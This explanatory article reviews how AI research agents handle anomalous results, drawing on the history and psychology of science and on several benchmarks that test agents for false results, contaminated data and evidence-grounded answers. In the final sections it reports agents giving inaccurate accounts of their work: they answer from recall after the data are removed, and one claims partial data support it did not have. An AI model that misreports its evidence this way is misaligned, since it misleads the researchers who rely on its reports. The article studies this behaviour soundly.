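# Whether AI research agents pursue anomalies or explain them away

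## What counts as an anomaly, and when it is right to explain one away

An AI research agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can plan, carry out and report research with little human help. The trained language model inside the agent is called the base model. Engineers build a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and control code around it to turn single answers into a sequence of actions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts that recur in these systems. Most systems search the published literature, execute code and other tools, divide the work among several agents (one of them usually a critic), revise a draft in response to the critic's objections, and keep a memory or shared notebook. A minority also operate laboratory hardware. The trace, which some papers call a trajectory, is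 the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

An AI research agent proposes a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, runs the experiment (often by writing and executing code) and interprets the output. It then either repeats the cycle or writes up the results. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also revise their hypotheses in light of the results. He distinguishes them from assistants, which support research tasks under close human direction, and from self-driving laboratories, which mainly optimise or explore within a fixed experimental domain. King traces AI Scientists back to Adam, a robot that studied the functions of yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam's software represented competing hypotheses in logic, selected experiments that would discriminate among them, ran those experiments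 with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis based on the results.

In Adam, a contrary result changed a number by rule. Most agents built on language models have no such mechanism. Their hypothesis exists as text in a plan, a notebook or a chain of reasoning, and nothing forces that text to change when a result contradicts it. Bisht and colleagues recommend that designers add a persistent record of beliefs that can change during an investigation. Without one, how an agent handles a contrary result depends on the base model, the scaffold and the model's prior knowledge from training.

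### Anomalies and their causes

The working hypothesis is the claim that an agent assumes or tries to support in its current experiments and interpretations. An anomaly is a result that would be improbable if the working hypothesis were true, whatever the cause turns out to be. The definition includes any cause because nobody knows the cause when the result first appears.

Take an agent that studies solid battery electrolytes, materials through which lithium ions move. From a supposed mechanism of ion transport it predicts a certain conductivity, and the measurement comes out ten times too low. At least four things could have happened:

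- Chance: the measurement is noisy, and this one landed far from the true value.
- An artefact, meaning a result that comes from a bug, contamination or faulty measurement and not from the thing under study. The geometry of the sample may have distorted the reading, or the synthesis may have left a second material in it.
- A false auxiliary assumption. The mechanism is right, but the calculation that led from mechanism to number assumed a crystal structure that the material does not have at that temperature.
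- A false hypothesis: the ions do not move in the supposed way.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out more than a century ago that a hypothesis H yields a prediction O only together with auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on. These assumptions can concern the instruments, the sample, the code or the background theory. If H and the assumptions together imply O, and O fails to appear, we can infer that H or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Chinn and Brewer (1993) conclude in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* that anomalous data can never logically compel anyone to give up a particular hypothesis.

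The faulty assumption may be a basic one. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which a theorem of crystallography rules out for periodic crystals. Colleagues were hostile to the finding for several years. The theorem and the measurement were both correct, but the assumption that a solid with such an orderly pattern must be periodic was wrong. Shechtman received a Nobel prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern because it conflicted with the training corpus. Nobody has tested this conjecture, but many of Shechtman's human colleagues dismissed the pattern for much the same reason.

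Duhem's point means that a researcher, human or machine, can always blame an anomaly on something other than the hypothesis, and doing so is often correct. Explaining an anomaly away is a fault only when the researcher keeps the working hypothesis by attributing the anomaly to an untested cause. For example, an agent that writes "probably a bug" and moves on has explained the anomaly away, even if there was a bug. To explain the anomaly, it would have had to look for the bug and find it.

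### Seven responses to contrary data

The educational psychologists Chinn and Brewer searched the history of science and the research on learning for cases of people who met data that contradicted their theories. They sorted the reactions into seven kinds and argued that scientists and schoolchildren have the same range of reactions. The kinds differ in whether people accept the data as valid, whether they can explain the data, and whether they change their theory.

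| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | Luis Alvarez's group reported excess iridium in the rock layer at the end of the Cretaceous, as evidence of an impact from space. At a later conference on mass extinctions, with Alvarez in the room, no palaeontologist mentioned iridium. |
| Reject | No | Yes, as error, chance or fraud | No | Most astronomers at first put Galileo's telescope observations down to the telescope. |
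| Exclude | Need not decide | No | No | For most of a century no discipline clearly owned Brownian motion, so any theorist could leave it to another field. |
| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newtonian mechanics and expected a Newtonian solution to turn up. |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Critics of Alvarez granted the iridium but proposed that it had seeped down from limestone above. |
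| Change the periphery | Yes | Yes | At the edges | An opponent of Galileo conceded that he saw mountains on the moon, then embedded them in a perfectly smooth, transparent crystal sphere. |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | At the core | Leading phlogiston chemists went over, one by one, to Lavoisier's oxygen theory. |

Chinn and Brewer later tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998). They found general support for it and added an eighth response.

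Six of the original seven responses protect the theory, but some of them can be legitimate. Holding an anomaly in abeyance can be honest, provided that someone returns to it. Rejecting or reinterpreting the data can be the start of a test. The limestone proposal was testable because a geologist can check how iridium is distributed in the layers above, whereas the crystal sphere couldn't be checked because its inventor had made it invisible.

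The same sentence can even contain both attitudes. In a classroom study that Chinn and Brewer describe, pupils believed that a light bulb uses up some of the current, but ammeters on each side of the bulb gave equal readings. One reaction was that "the apparatus is bust". Another blamed the bulb and then the battery, and added "let's change them". Only the second reaction leads to an experiment. In another study, 45% of chemistry undergraduates whose correct data contradicted their beliefs declared the data wrong. Of those, just over half named a specific flaw in the method. The rest gave a vague reason or only asserted that there had been an error, which leaves nothing to check.

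### Recognition and conceptual change

Thomas Kuhn claimed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a field changes its basic concepts after its members recognise anomalies that the old concepts cannot accommodate. If he is right, how people treat anomalies matters beyond the single experiment. People who don't recognise that a result contradicts the old concepts have no reason, from that result, to look for new ones.

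Kuhn thought that even a recognised, stubborn discrepancy normally calls for no drastic response, because there are always some and ordinary work eventually resolves most of them. In the standard example, astronomers recognised and measured a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit but kept Newton's theory for decades, until general relativity accounted for the orbit. Chemists needed more than ten years of experiments to move away from phlogiston, and they had Lavoisier's theory to replace it. Chinn and Brewer say that a person's response to an anomaly depends on four things: what the person already believes and how firmly, whether an alternative theory is available, how good the data are, and how carefully the person processes them.

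The psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who spent a year in molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s, gave a more social account. In a 1995 passage quoted in the blog post *How real science labs work* (2014), he says that three conditions together bring about significant conceptual change: a surprising finding occurs, the researcher believes it is not due to error, and other members of the group challenge the researcher's interpretation. Two of these come after the surprise, so an AI research agent that handles anomalies well would meet a precondition for revising its concepts but might still be unable to revise them.

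### How people do

Judging how agents handle anomalies requires a standard of comparison. Humans provide one, and they handle anomalies less well than the textbook picture of science suggests, though better than early experiments made it seem.

The best known of those experiments is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, which Dunbar and Klahr (2012) describe in full in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*. The experimenter has a rule in mind for sequences of three numbers and tells participants that 2-4-6 fits it. Participants propose other triads, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they feel sure. Most start with the guess "even numbers increasing by two", try 8-10-12 and 14-16-18, get a yes each time and announce their guess, but the correct rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Wason concluded that people try to confirm their hypotheses when they should try to refute them.

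Participants in this task go wrong before they see any anomaly. Every triad that fits the narrow guess also fits the broad rule, so a participant who tests only examples of the guess can never receive a contrary answer. The triad 1-2-3 would have produced one. *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994), a thesis from Dunbar's group, reviews the reply by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, who called the habit a "positive test strategy" and defended it as a sensible one that fails in the special case Wason had found. Where the true rule is narrower than the guess, or only overlaps with it, testing examples of the guess often turns up contrary evidence, and they thought those situations might be more common outside the laboratory.

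How people respond to contrary evidence depends on the task. In a simulated universe that Clifford Mynatt and colleagues programmed in 1977, most participants who met unambiguous contrary evidence dropped their hypothesis. In a more complex version a year later, most kept it. Michael Gorman told participants in a rule-discovery task that some of the feedback might be wrong, although none of it was. They tended to dismiss contrary answers as errors, and those told to seek disconfirmation found the correct rule less often than participants who got no such warning, partly because they spent time double-checking. The possibility of error, which every real experiment carries, helped people keep their hypotheses despite contrary evidence.

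The most useful figures on working scientists come from *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), by Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues. The paper analyses 12 weekly meetings in three leading molecular biology laboratories, covering 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results, 223, went against the scientists' predictions. The scientists blamed the method for 196 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27, or 12%. At that point their response looks the same as that of Gorman's participants.

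The scientists then followed up 154 of the 223 contrary results, using the same method, a modified one or similar control conditions. The contrary result recurred in 84 cases, and they gave theoretical explanations for 51 of these and methodological ones for 33. The share of theoretical explanations therefore rose from 12% initially to 61% for results that had recurred. In interviews after the meetings, the scientists justified their initial caution by the high base rate of methodological error. The contrary result did not recur in the other 70 follow-ups, which suggests that their caution was reasonable.

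The same paper reports a small controlled version with 32 participants, who judged whether a red pill made people happy. At first, participants discounted data that conflicted with the theory they had read about how the pill worked. After 40 cases, the most anyone saw, the theory no longer reliably affected how well they told strong data from weak.

An earlier, smaller count suggests that scientists pursue anomalies more readily. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar reports four meetings of a single laboratory, with 22 expected findings, 18 unexpected ones and 30 from exploratory experiments in which the scientists had predicted nothing. Members of the group exchanged comments 176 times over unexpected findings and 23 times over expected ones. Ten of the unexpected findings contradicted the hypothesis outright, and eight of those led to new hypotheses. Dunbar saw little attempt to explain unexpected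 findings away, which is hard to reconcile with the larger count, in which scientists blamed method for 196 of 223 results. He and Baker had chosen that laboratory because it had plenty of both expected and unexpected findings, and 18 findings are few, so the larger count is the safer guide. The smaller study also found that scientists ignored an unexpected finding when it came early in a project and touched only an auxiliary hypothesis, but attended to it when it came late or challenged a core assumption of the field.

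All of these people worked in laboratories that Dunbar had chosen for their distinction, so their record is a demanding standard. Even they left 69 contrary results without a follow-up.

### Suspecting a bug: a worked example

A numerical example illustrates the scientists' defence that most surprises are mistakes. Suppose that before an agent runs an experiment, there is a 0.80 probability that the working hypothesis is true and the code is sound, a 0.05 probability that a rival hypothesis is true and the code is sound, and a 0.15 probability that the code has a bug. The experiment then produces a result that has a probability of 0.02 under the working hypothesis, but 0.5 under either the rival hypothesis or a bug.

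To get the new probabilities, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the result in that state, which gives 0.016, 0.025 and 0.075, and divides each product by their sum, 0.116. Suppose the agent then runs a check on the code that misses a bug 5% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and the code passes. The bug's probability is multiplied by 0.05, and all three probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

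| State | Before the result | Probability of the result | After the result | Probability that the check passes | After the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hypothesis true, code sound | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Rival true, code sound | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Bug | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

(The middle column of new probabilities adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

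After the result, a bug is the most likely explanation, three times as likely as the rival hypothesis. It is rational to suspect one, and an agent that immediately dropped its own hypothesis would also be making a mistake. After the check, the rival is the most likely explanation and a bug is very unlikely. An agent is therefore wrong to skip the check, but not to suspect a bug.

We can also calculate how skipping the check affects an agent's confidence in the working hypothesis. The calculation assumes that bugs are equally likely whichever hypothesis is true, and that output from buggy code carries no information about either. Counting the cases with a bug, the working hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.94. The anomaly lowers this to 0.75, and the passed check lowers it to 0.44. An agent that treats "probably a bug" as "certainly a bug" stays at 0.94, as if it had never run the experiment.

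The outcome depends mostly on two of the inputs. One is how often bugs occur. If the prior for a bug were 0.02, with the difference added to the prior for the working hypothesis, the rival would be the most probable explanation immediately after the result, at 0.47 against 0.19 for a bug. The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, reckoned that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. That base rate doesn't help a scientist identify the other 5%. An agent that writes new code for each experiment may well have a high rate of bugs, which makes it more reasonable to suspect a bug and more necessary to check for one.

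The probabilities also depend on the quality of the check. A check that misses half of all bugs leaves them at 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48, with a bug still the most likely explanation. Rerunning the same code with a new random seed is an even weaker check when the bug is systematic, because the bug will reproduce the result. A rerun does guard against chance, an explanation the example leaves out. To separate an artefact from a discovery, an agent has to vary the method, as the molecular biologists did in some of their follow-ups.

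The prior of 0.15 for a bug applies equally when a result comes out as predicted, so it does not justify checking only unexpected results. In the laboratories that Fugelsang and colleagues studied, however, an expected result typically led straight to the next planned experiment. A researcher who debugs only unwelcome results will miss the bugs that favour the hypothesis.

### Where an anomaly can be lost

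In the example, the result is noticed, the probabilities are updated and the check is carried out. But in an actual run, an agent can fail to pursue an anomaly at several stages.

The agent may fail to notice an anomaly, so the contrary number stays in an output file and never enters its reasoning. It may notice the anomaly and mention it in its trace, but still write the conclusion it would have written anyway. To revise its belief, the agent must change its hypothesis because of the evidence and then work from the new one, not just reword its conclusion. To follow up, it must do new work, such as checking the code or running an experiment for which the working hypothesis and its rival predict different results. An agent can follow up before it revises its hypothesis, and it should do so when the probability of a bug is 0.65.

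In the last step, reporting, an agent may still leave out an anomaly that it found and even tested. Overclaiming means reporting more success or generality than the recorded experiments support. Readers who see only the paper can't detect overclaiming, so detecting it depends on whether anyone keeps the trace and reads it.

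## Whether agents notice a wrong or unexpected result

Researchers test whether agents notice errors by planting one, so that they know what there was to notice, and looking for signs that the agent noticed it, such as a repeated experiment or a warning in its report. Noticing is still hard to measure because an agent may notice a problem without showing it. An agent may also constantly repeat experiments or give warnings, even when the results are sound, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

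### False results in a simulated project

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 published neuroscience papers into simulated research projects. A language model, GPT-5-Pro, broke each paper into a "research tree" containing the overall topic, its subtopics, and the studies and results for each subtopic. The tree also records which subtopics depend on earlier results, since it makes little sense to look for an effect's mechanism before establishing that the effect exists. Two models checked the trees, and Cui reviewed by hand whatever they flagged.

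An agent starts with the topic and proposes a subtopic in its own words. The software matches the proposal to the closest subtopic in the tree and gives hints if nothing is close enough. The agent then proposes a study, the software substitutes the nearest study from the paper, and the agent receives the result. It can then choose redo_study, explore_new_subtopic or draw_conclusion. The prompt recommends redo_study if the outcomes "deviate from your expectations or appear unreliable".

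Some of the results are plausible but false. They contradict the paper, and none of them could support its real conclusion. At randomness level *a*, the software returns a false result with probability 10*a*%, so level 3 means 30%. Cui counts a false result as spotted if the agent's next action is redo_study, and calls the share of false results spotted the hit rate.

Cui tested five models from 2025: o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents generally repeated studies more often as the randomness level rose, which looks like growing caution, but the hit rates were less reassuring. As a baseline, Cui showed the models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right about half the time. Inside the simulated project, the hit rate, which Cui plots by model and randomness level, could fall below that.

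An agent can repeat more studies at higher levels without becoming more cautious. Suppose it repeats 40% of false results and 2% of true ones at every level. At level 0, where no results are false, it repeats 2% of all results. At level 5, where half are false, it repeats 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%. The agent repeats about ten times as many studies, but its ability to tell false results from true ones hasn't changed.

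The same arithmetic makes the comparison with chance somewhat doubtful. Cui found that agents repeated true results far less often than false ones, with a false-alarm rate near zero. A hit rate of 40% with almost no false alarms is much better than guessing, because an agent that guessed would repeat 40% of the true results too. The figure of one half comes from a test in which every item was false, so a model that guesses would score the same as one that recognises half the errors and trusts everything else. The experiment does show that these agents let many false results through because they trusted what the environment returned.

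Cui attributes the misses to the length of the task. As a project goes on, the model must follow a growing record, plan its next step and keep its account coherent, which Cui argues makes it less likely to question the latest result. Cui calls this "cognitive tunneling". The hypothesis is reasonable, but the comparison behind it changes both the length of the context and the question the models were given. In the isolated test, they had to judge whether a statement was valid, whereas in the project they had to choose what to do next. Either change could have lowered the hit rate. Comparing how often models notice false results early and late in a run would help to separate the two effects.

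### Is "redo at once" a fair measure?

Repeating a study immediately is a sensible response in this environment. The false results come from random draws, so a second run will often return the true one, and the prompt explicitly offers the option. But counting immediate repeats is too strict a measure of noticing in some ways. Agents in InquiTree write a line of reasoning before each action, but only the action counts. An agent scores the same as one that noticed nothing if it writes "this is odd" and moves on, chooses its next subtopic to test the odd result from another direction, or recognises the error three studies later when a new result conflicts with it. This measure would also have missed the follow-ups in which Fugelsang's molecular biologists changed their method.

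Some of the misses may be reasonable, because a plausible false result may not conflict with anything the agent has seen so far. If the agent's working hypothesis makes the false result at least as probable as the true one, the result is not an anomaly for that agent, and only prior knowledge of the field or of the paper itself would expose it as false. The hit rate is best read as a measure of how often agents act on suspicion immediately, which is a lower bound on how often they are suspicious.

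### Contaminated data and sound data

A defect in real data gives an agent something definite to find. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with single-cell RNA sequencing, which captures cells in separate droplets and counts the RNA from each gene in each droplet. Stray RNA from the sample also gets into the droplets. In the illustration, an agent looking for a gene that marks out cell group X misses this contamination, sees that "Gene S" is relatively abundant in the group, and accepts it as a marker. The agent then proposes that Gene S drives the function of those cells, and the laboratory plans its next experiments around Gene S, which is a contaminant.

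Some droplets contain no cell, so any RNA in them must be background contamination. An agent can use these droplets to detect and estimate the contamination, then remove it from the other droplets' data. One of DISCERN's tasks requires agents to do this on a public dataset of human blood cells.

That task is one of 79 at the benchmark's first level, which covers data integrity in eight areas of the life sciences. Huang and colleagues planted a defect in 64 of the tasks, such as swapped sample labels or duplicate records. Another eight are clean controls, and the remaining seven look suspicious but contain no defect. In one of these seven, a blood sample differs sharply from the others because the patient had severe COVID-19, and the agent should keep it. Agents are not told whether a problem is present. An agent earns partial credit for recognising a defect and more for diagnosing it correctly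 and dealing with it. On clean data, it earns full credit only by accepting the data.

A second level has 102 tasks with problems planted in the analysis. In one, the agent must map a chemical mark that spreads over broad stretches of DNA, but the software looks for narrow peaks by default. The program runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete but breaks up the broad regions and understates their total size. The table gives scores out of 100 for the eight models that Huang and colleagues ranked.

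| Model | Data integrity, overall | Handling of planted defects | Judgement of clean data | Recognising problems in an analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 91 | 42 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.3 | 84 | 71 | 86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.5 | 87 | 54 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1 | 79 | 46 | 80 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.7 | 82 | 62 | 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.0 | 73 | 58 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 77 | 54 | 61 |
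| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 | 46 | 25 | 31 |

These rubric scores combine noticing, diagnosis and repair, so GPT-6 Astra's 91 does not mean it noticed 91% of the defects. But the current models deal with most planted defects, and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scores far lower.

The agents were weaker on sound data. Across all eight models, they correctly accepted the data in only 19 of 64 evaluations on clean controls (30%). GPT-6 Astra, the best at handling defects, accepted one of its eight clean datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. With eight controls per model, the individual rates are rough, but the low overall rate changes how the detection scores should be read, because a model that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every defect. Such a model will also be inclined to reject a true surprise as bad data, which is the first step in explaining an anomaly away.

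DISCERN and InquiTree found opposite errors. The agents in InquiTree hardly ever doubted a sound result but missed many false ones, while those in DISCERN caught most defects but also doubted sound data. The models in DISCERN are mostly newer, which may account for part of the difference. The tasks also differ, since the agent's job at DISCERN's first level is to check the data, which is only incidental to the task in InquiTree.

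### Looking at a plot and missing what it shows

In ordinary research nobody plants the error or announces a check, and scientists often discover errors by plotting their intermediate results. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coding agents do the same. The pipeline starts with videos of fruit flies whose neurons experimenters activate with light, and ends with statistics on how the flies walk. The study divided the pipeline into seven stages and compared the agents' software at each stage with labelled data or with the code scientists rely on.

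Body tracking, in which the software must follow several flies through a video, depends more on visual inspection than any other stage. The agents received no correct answers and no score to optimise, so they had to judge for themselves whether the tracking worked. All 12 attempts failed. The agents viewed images of their output more often here than in any other stage, but the images seldom led to better software. In six of the eight attempts with more than one version, the agent submitted something worse than its best version, and in four it submitted something worse than its first. In one submission, every correct detection was to the side of its fly and false detections were frequent.

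Horstmann and colleagues read the traces of the two agent systems that could view images, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. They grouped consecutive image views that served the same question into episodes and sorted the episodes by outcome. In some, the image revealed a fault and the agent fixed it. In others there was no fault to find. The failures fell into three kinds:

- Mistargeted: the agent made a plot that could not answer its question.
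- Latent miss: the plot showed a real fault, but the agent misread it or did not perceive it.
- Dismissed: the agent perceived the fault and then reasoned that it was harmless.

All three were common, and together they outnumbered the improvements in every stage where agents viewed images. Only the latent miss is strictly a failure to notice. A dismissed fault is an anomaly explained away. A mistargeted plot resembles the tests chosen by Wason's participants, which could not have produced a contrary answer. The researchers sorted the cases by reading the agents' stated reasoning, which may not include everything the model picked up from an image.

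The same agents did much better when they had a numerical measure of their performance. In keypoint tracking, the software locates 21 points on each fly's body, and the agent can measure its error against labelled examples. In every attempt there that produced several versions, the last was better than the first. A drop in a score is an anomaly that needs no interpretation, but numbers did not always help. In four cases an agent mistook the total processor time of a training run for elapsed time, concluded that the run had taken 13 to 42 times longer than it had, and stopped it.

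The researchers ran into an anomaly of their own while building the tests. Agents kept failing on the same experiments at the stage that aligns the flies' paths to a common coordinate system. When the researchers inspected the data visually, they found that the fault was in their own reference solution, which had flipped coordinates.

### Seeing without saying

A latent miss leaves open whether the model was unable to see the fault or could have reported it if asked. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) separates these possibilities by giving the same model the same input under different instructions. The idea comes from experiments on human inattentional blindness. In one that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a gorilla inserted into the images.

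Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule together with a life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. An open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings. A focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and a strict one told the model to report the nodule and mention nothing else. Shin scores each case 1 if the model reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it does not, and defines the gap as

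gap = R(open) − R(task),

where R(open) is the score under the open instruction and R(task) the score under a narrower one. The average includes only cases with R(open) = 1. If a model cannot report the finding even when asked openly, the case drops out, so inability cannot produce a gap.

The four models in the main experiment reported the dangerous finding essentially every time under the open instruction. Under the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None reported it under the strict instruction. The two OpenAI models completed the nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten, so they would have scored well on a test of the assigned task alone.

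One objection is that the models were following instructions. Shin replies that an instruction also causes the human effect, since people miss the gorilla because they have been told to attend to something else. This doesn't answer the objection for the strict condition, in which a model would have had to disobey to mention the finding. The focused instruction is more informative because it doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, and a human colleague asked for a nodule work-up would be expected to mention a collapsed lung. The design still can't show whether the model detected the finding during the focused task and left it out or never took it into account, only that the model could have reported it.

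A further experiment suggests that the scope of the answer affects whether models report the dangerous finding. When Shin added a single narrow question about the nodule, reports of the finding fell from 100% to nearly zero and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the answers grew longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 again mentioned the finding, in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still did not. Research agents write long traces, which might protect them from this effect, but they also work through narrow subtasks such as "compute the accuracy on the test set". Shin tested only single prompts, so how far the effect applies to agents is unknown.

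Stronger models did not reliably mention the finding under the narrower instructions. On 24 of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned it, and GPT-5 never did in its valid answers, though only nine pairs of answers were usable for its focused condition. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when the instruction forbade any other finding or safety caveat.

Shin tested adding a second model in only one system. GPT-4o mini wrote the narrow report, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the report against the original case for critical omissions. The pair reported the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, compared with none for GPT-4o mini alone. On 24 matched cases without such a finding, the second model raised three false alerts. Language models judged all the answers in these experiments, and Shin recommends adding human experts.

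An agent may report a problem but not take it into account in its conclusions. At DISCERN's second level, agents fully recognised the planted problem in 425 evaluations, but in 126 of these they earned only half the credit for conclusions that reflected it. The share with half credit ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agents that state that evidence is missing and answer anyway have also noticed and named a problem.

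## Whether conclusions change when the data change

An agent can base a conclusion on the study's data or on its prior knowledge. When both support the same answer, a correct conclusion doesn't show which one the agent relied on.

Many benchmarks for research agents don't test whether an agent's conclusions would change if the data changed, because they supply a dataset and a question and compare the final answer with a fixed answer key. Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025) introduced one such benchmark, BAISBench, in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*. They used GPT-4o to turn the findings of 41 published studies of gene expression in single cells into 193 multiple-choice questions, which agents answer using the study's data. Five graduate-level bioinformaticians each answered a fifth of the questions, and the best agent system scored about as well as they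 did. Luo and colleagues concluded that such systems are starting to become real participants in data-driven discovery, though they concede that the questions test whether an agent can recover established findings.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents' correct answers come from the data. They changed the data, kept the question the same, and reran the same agents.

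### Why a single run cannot show where an answer came from

Suppose agent A loads a file, computes the average activity of four genes in each cell type, and names the gene that stands out in the relevant cells. Agent B writes the same code, gets the same output and gives the same answer, but would have named that gene whatever the file contained. Anyone who grades them on this run alone must give them the same grade, even though only agent A's answer depends on the data.

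Zhang and Li state this as a proposition. For any trace and answer that an agent produces on a dataset E, there are two possible agents that produce the same trace and answer on E but respond differently to some change in E. The proof is the construction above, and it holds however carefully the grader reads the trace. To tell the agents apart, the grader needs a second run on data changed in a known way. Only an experiment can show how often real agents resemble agent B.

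### Three edits to each dataset

For each question, Zhang and Li fixed a reference statistic in advance. This is a quantity that anyone can compute from the file and that determines which option the data support. If the question asks which gene marks a type of cell, the statistic is each gene's average expression in those cells minus its average in all other cells, and the data support the gene with the largest difference. They then made three edited versions of each dataset:

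- Evidence intact: they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the cell barcodes and donors. The statistic must still select the original option.
- Evidence withdrawn: they deleted the gene in question, removed one of the groups that the question compares, or made the candidate groups equal in size. The statistic must no longer select any option.
- Evidence reversed: they swapped the values of two genes, moved a gene's expression to another cell type, or thinned out one population of cells. The statistic must now select a particular different option.

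They recomputed the statistic on every file and accepted a version only if the statistic behaved as required. They also had to remove anything in the files that could reveal the edit. During development, one agent found an old file name in a compressed file's header and worked out that two files had been swapped. Single-cell files can also contain precomputed summaries, which would have preserved the original evidence. Every file, including the unedited ones, was therefore run through the same program to remove such traces.

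### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Write a(E) for the agent's answer on the original data, a(W) for its answer after withdrawal and a(R) for its answer after reversal. Let k be the key and k′ the option that the reversed data support. An agent "flags" W if it states explicitly that the data do not support an answer. Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA, as

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = k, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags W), and a(R) = k′ ].

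A correct answer counts only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and changes its answer to match when the evidence is reversed. An agent that already knew the answer can still get credit if its answer responds to the data. A stricter variant accepts only an explicit flag when the evidence is removed, since an agent might change its answer for no good reason.

For example, one question asks which of four genes "was used to identify endothelial cells", the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The answer key lists PECAM1, which the original data support. The withdrawn version of the data lacks PECAM1. The reversed version swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, in every cell, so PAX7 has the endothelial pattern. All 16 runs named PECAM1 on the original data and on the intact version, but their answers diverged on the withdrawn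 and reversed versions.

| Runs | Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (all Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, flagged | PAX7 | Derived from the data |
| 2 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | PECAM1, not flagged | PAX7 | Elimination |
| 11 (the other agents and one more GPT-5.6 Terra run) | PECAM1, not flagged | PECAM1 | Recall |

Accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, and EGA is 3 out of 16. After data were withdrawn, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 "is not in the dataset's gene list" but named it anyway as "the only option left". It then reported that the data partly supported its answer, which does not count as a flag, yet the run gets full marks on the benchmark.

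The labels in the last column describe behaviour, and Zhang and Li do not claim to have observed recall inside the model. "Elimination" means that the agent keeps its answer when the evidence for it disappears but changes it when another option gains support. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent can reach PECAM1 by ruling them out.

### What the agents did

Few questions suit this method, because a single statistic has to decide the answer. Of BAISBench's 193 questions, 22 qualified, and Zhang and Li dropped four because the original data did not support the official answer, leaving 18 questions from 13 studies. Zhang and Li also added four problems from *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a statistical genetics benchmark that uses simulated data so that the correct answers are known.

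The experiment used five base models and three scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Biomni, which is designed for biomedical research. Agents had no web access and got the same prompt for every version of a question. Each agent ran three times per version, except Biomni, which ran once. The table gives percentages for the 18 single-cell questions.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flags withdrawal | Follows reversal | EGA |
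|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | not run | 28 | 67 | 39 |

Access to the data raised the combined accuracy of the three Claude Code agents by only 12 percentage points, from 83% to 95%. Their EGA was 41%. Chance variation cannot explain the gap, because the agents gave the same answer on the intact version as on the original 98% of the time, which is also how often two runs on the original agreed.

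When the evidence was missing, the agent said in 35% of the Claude runs that the data could not answer the question, but in 84% of those runs it still gave the answer in the key. In many other runs, the agent showed some awareness of the problem. Average confidence fell from 90 to 69 on a scale of 100, and agents still claimed full support from the data in only 16% of runs. They also worked longer, for a median of 49 seconds compared with 30 on the original files. Usually they used the extra time to confirm that the gene or group was missing, and then gave the answer in the key.

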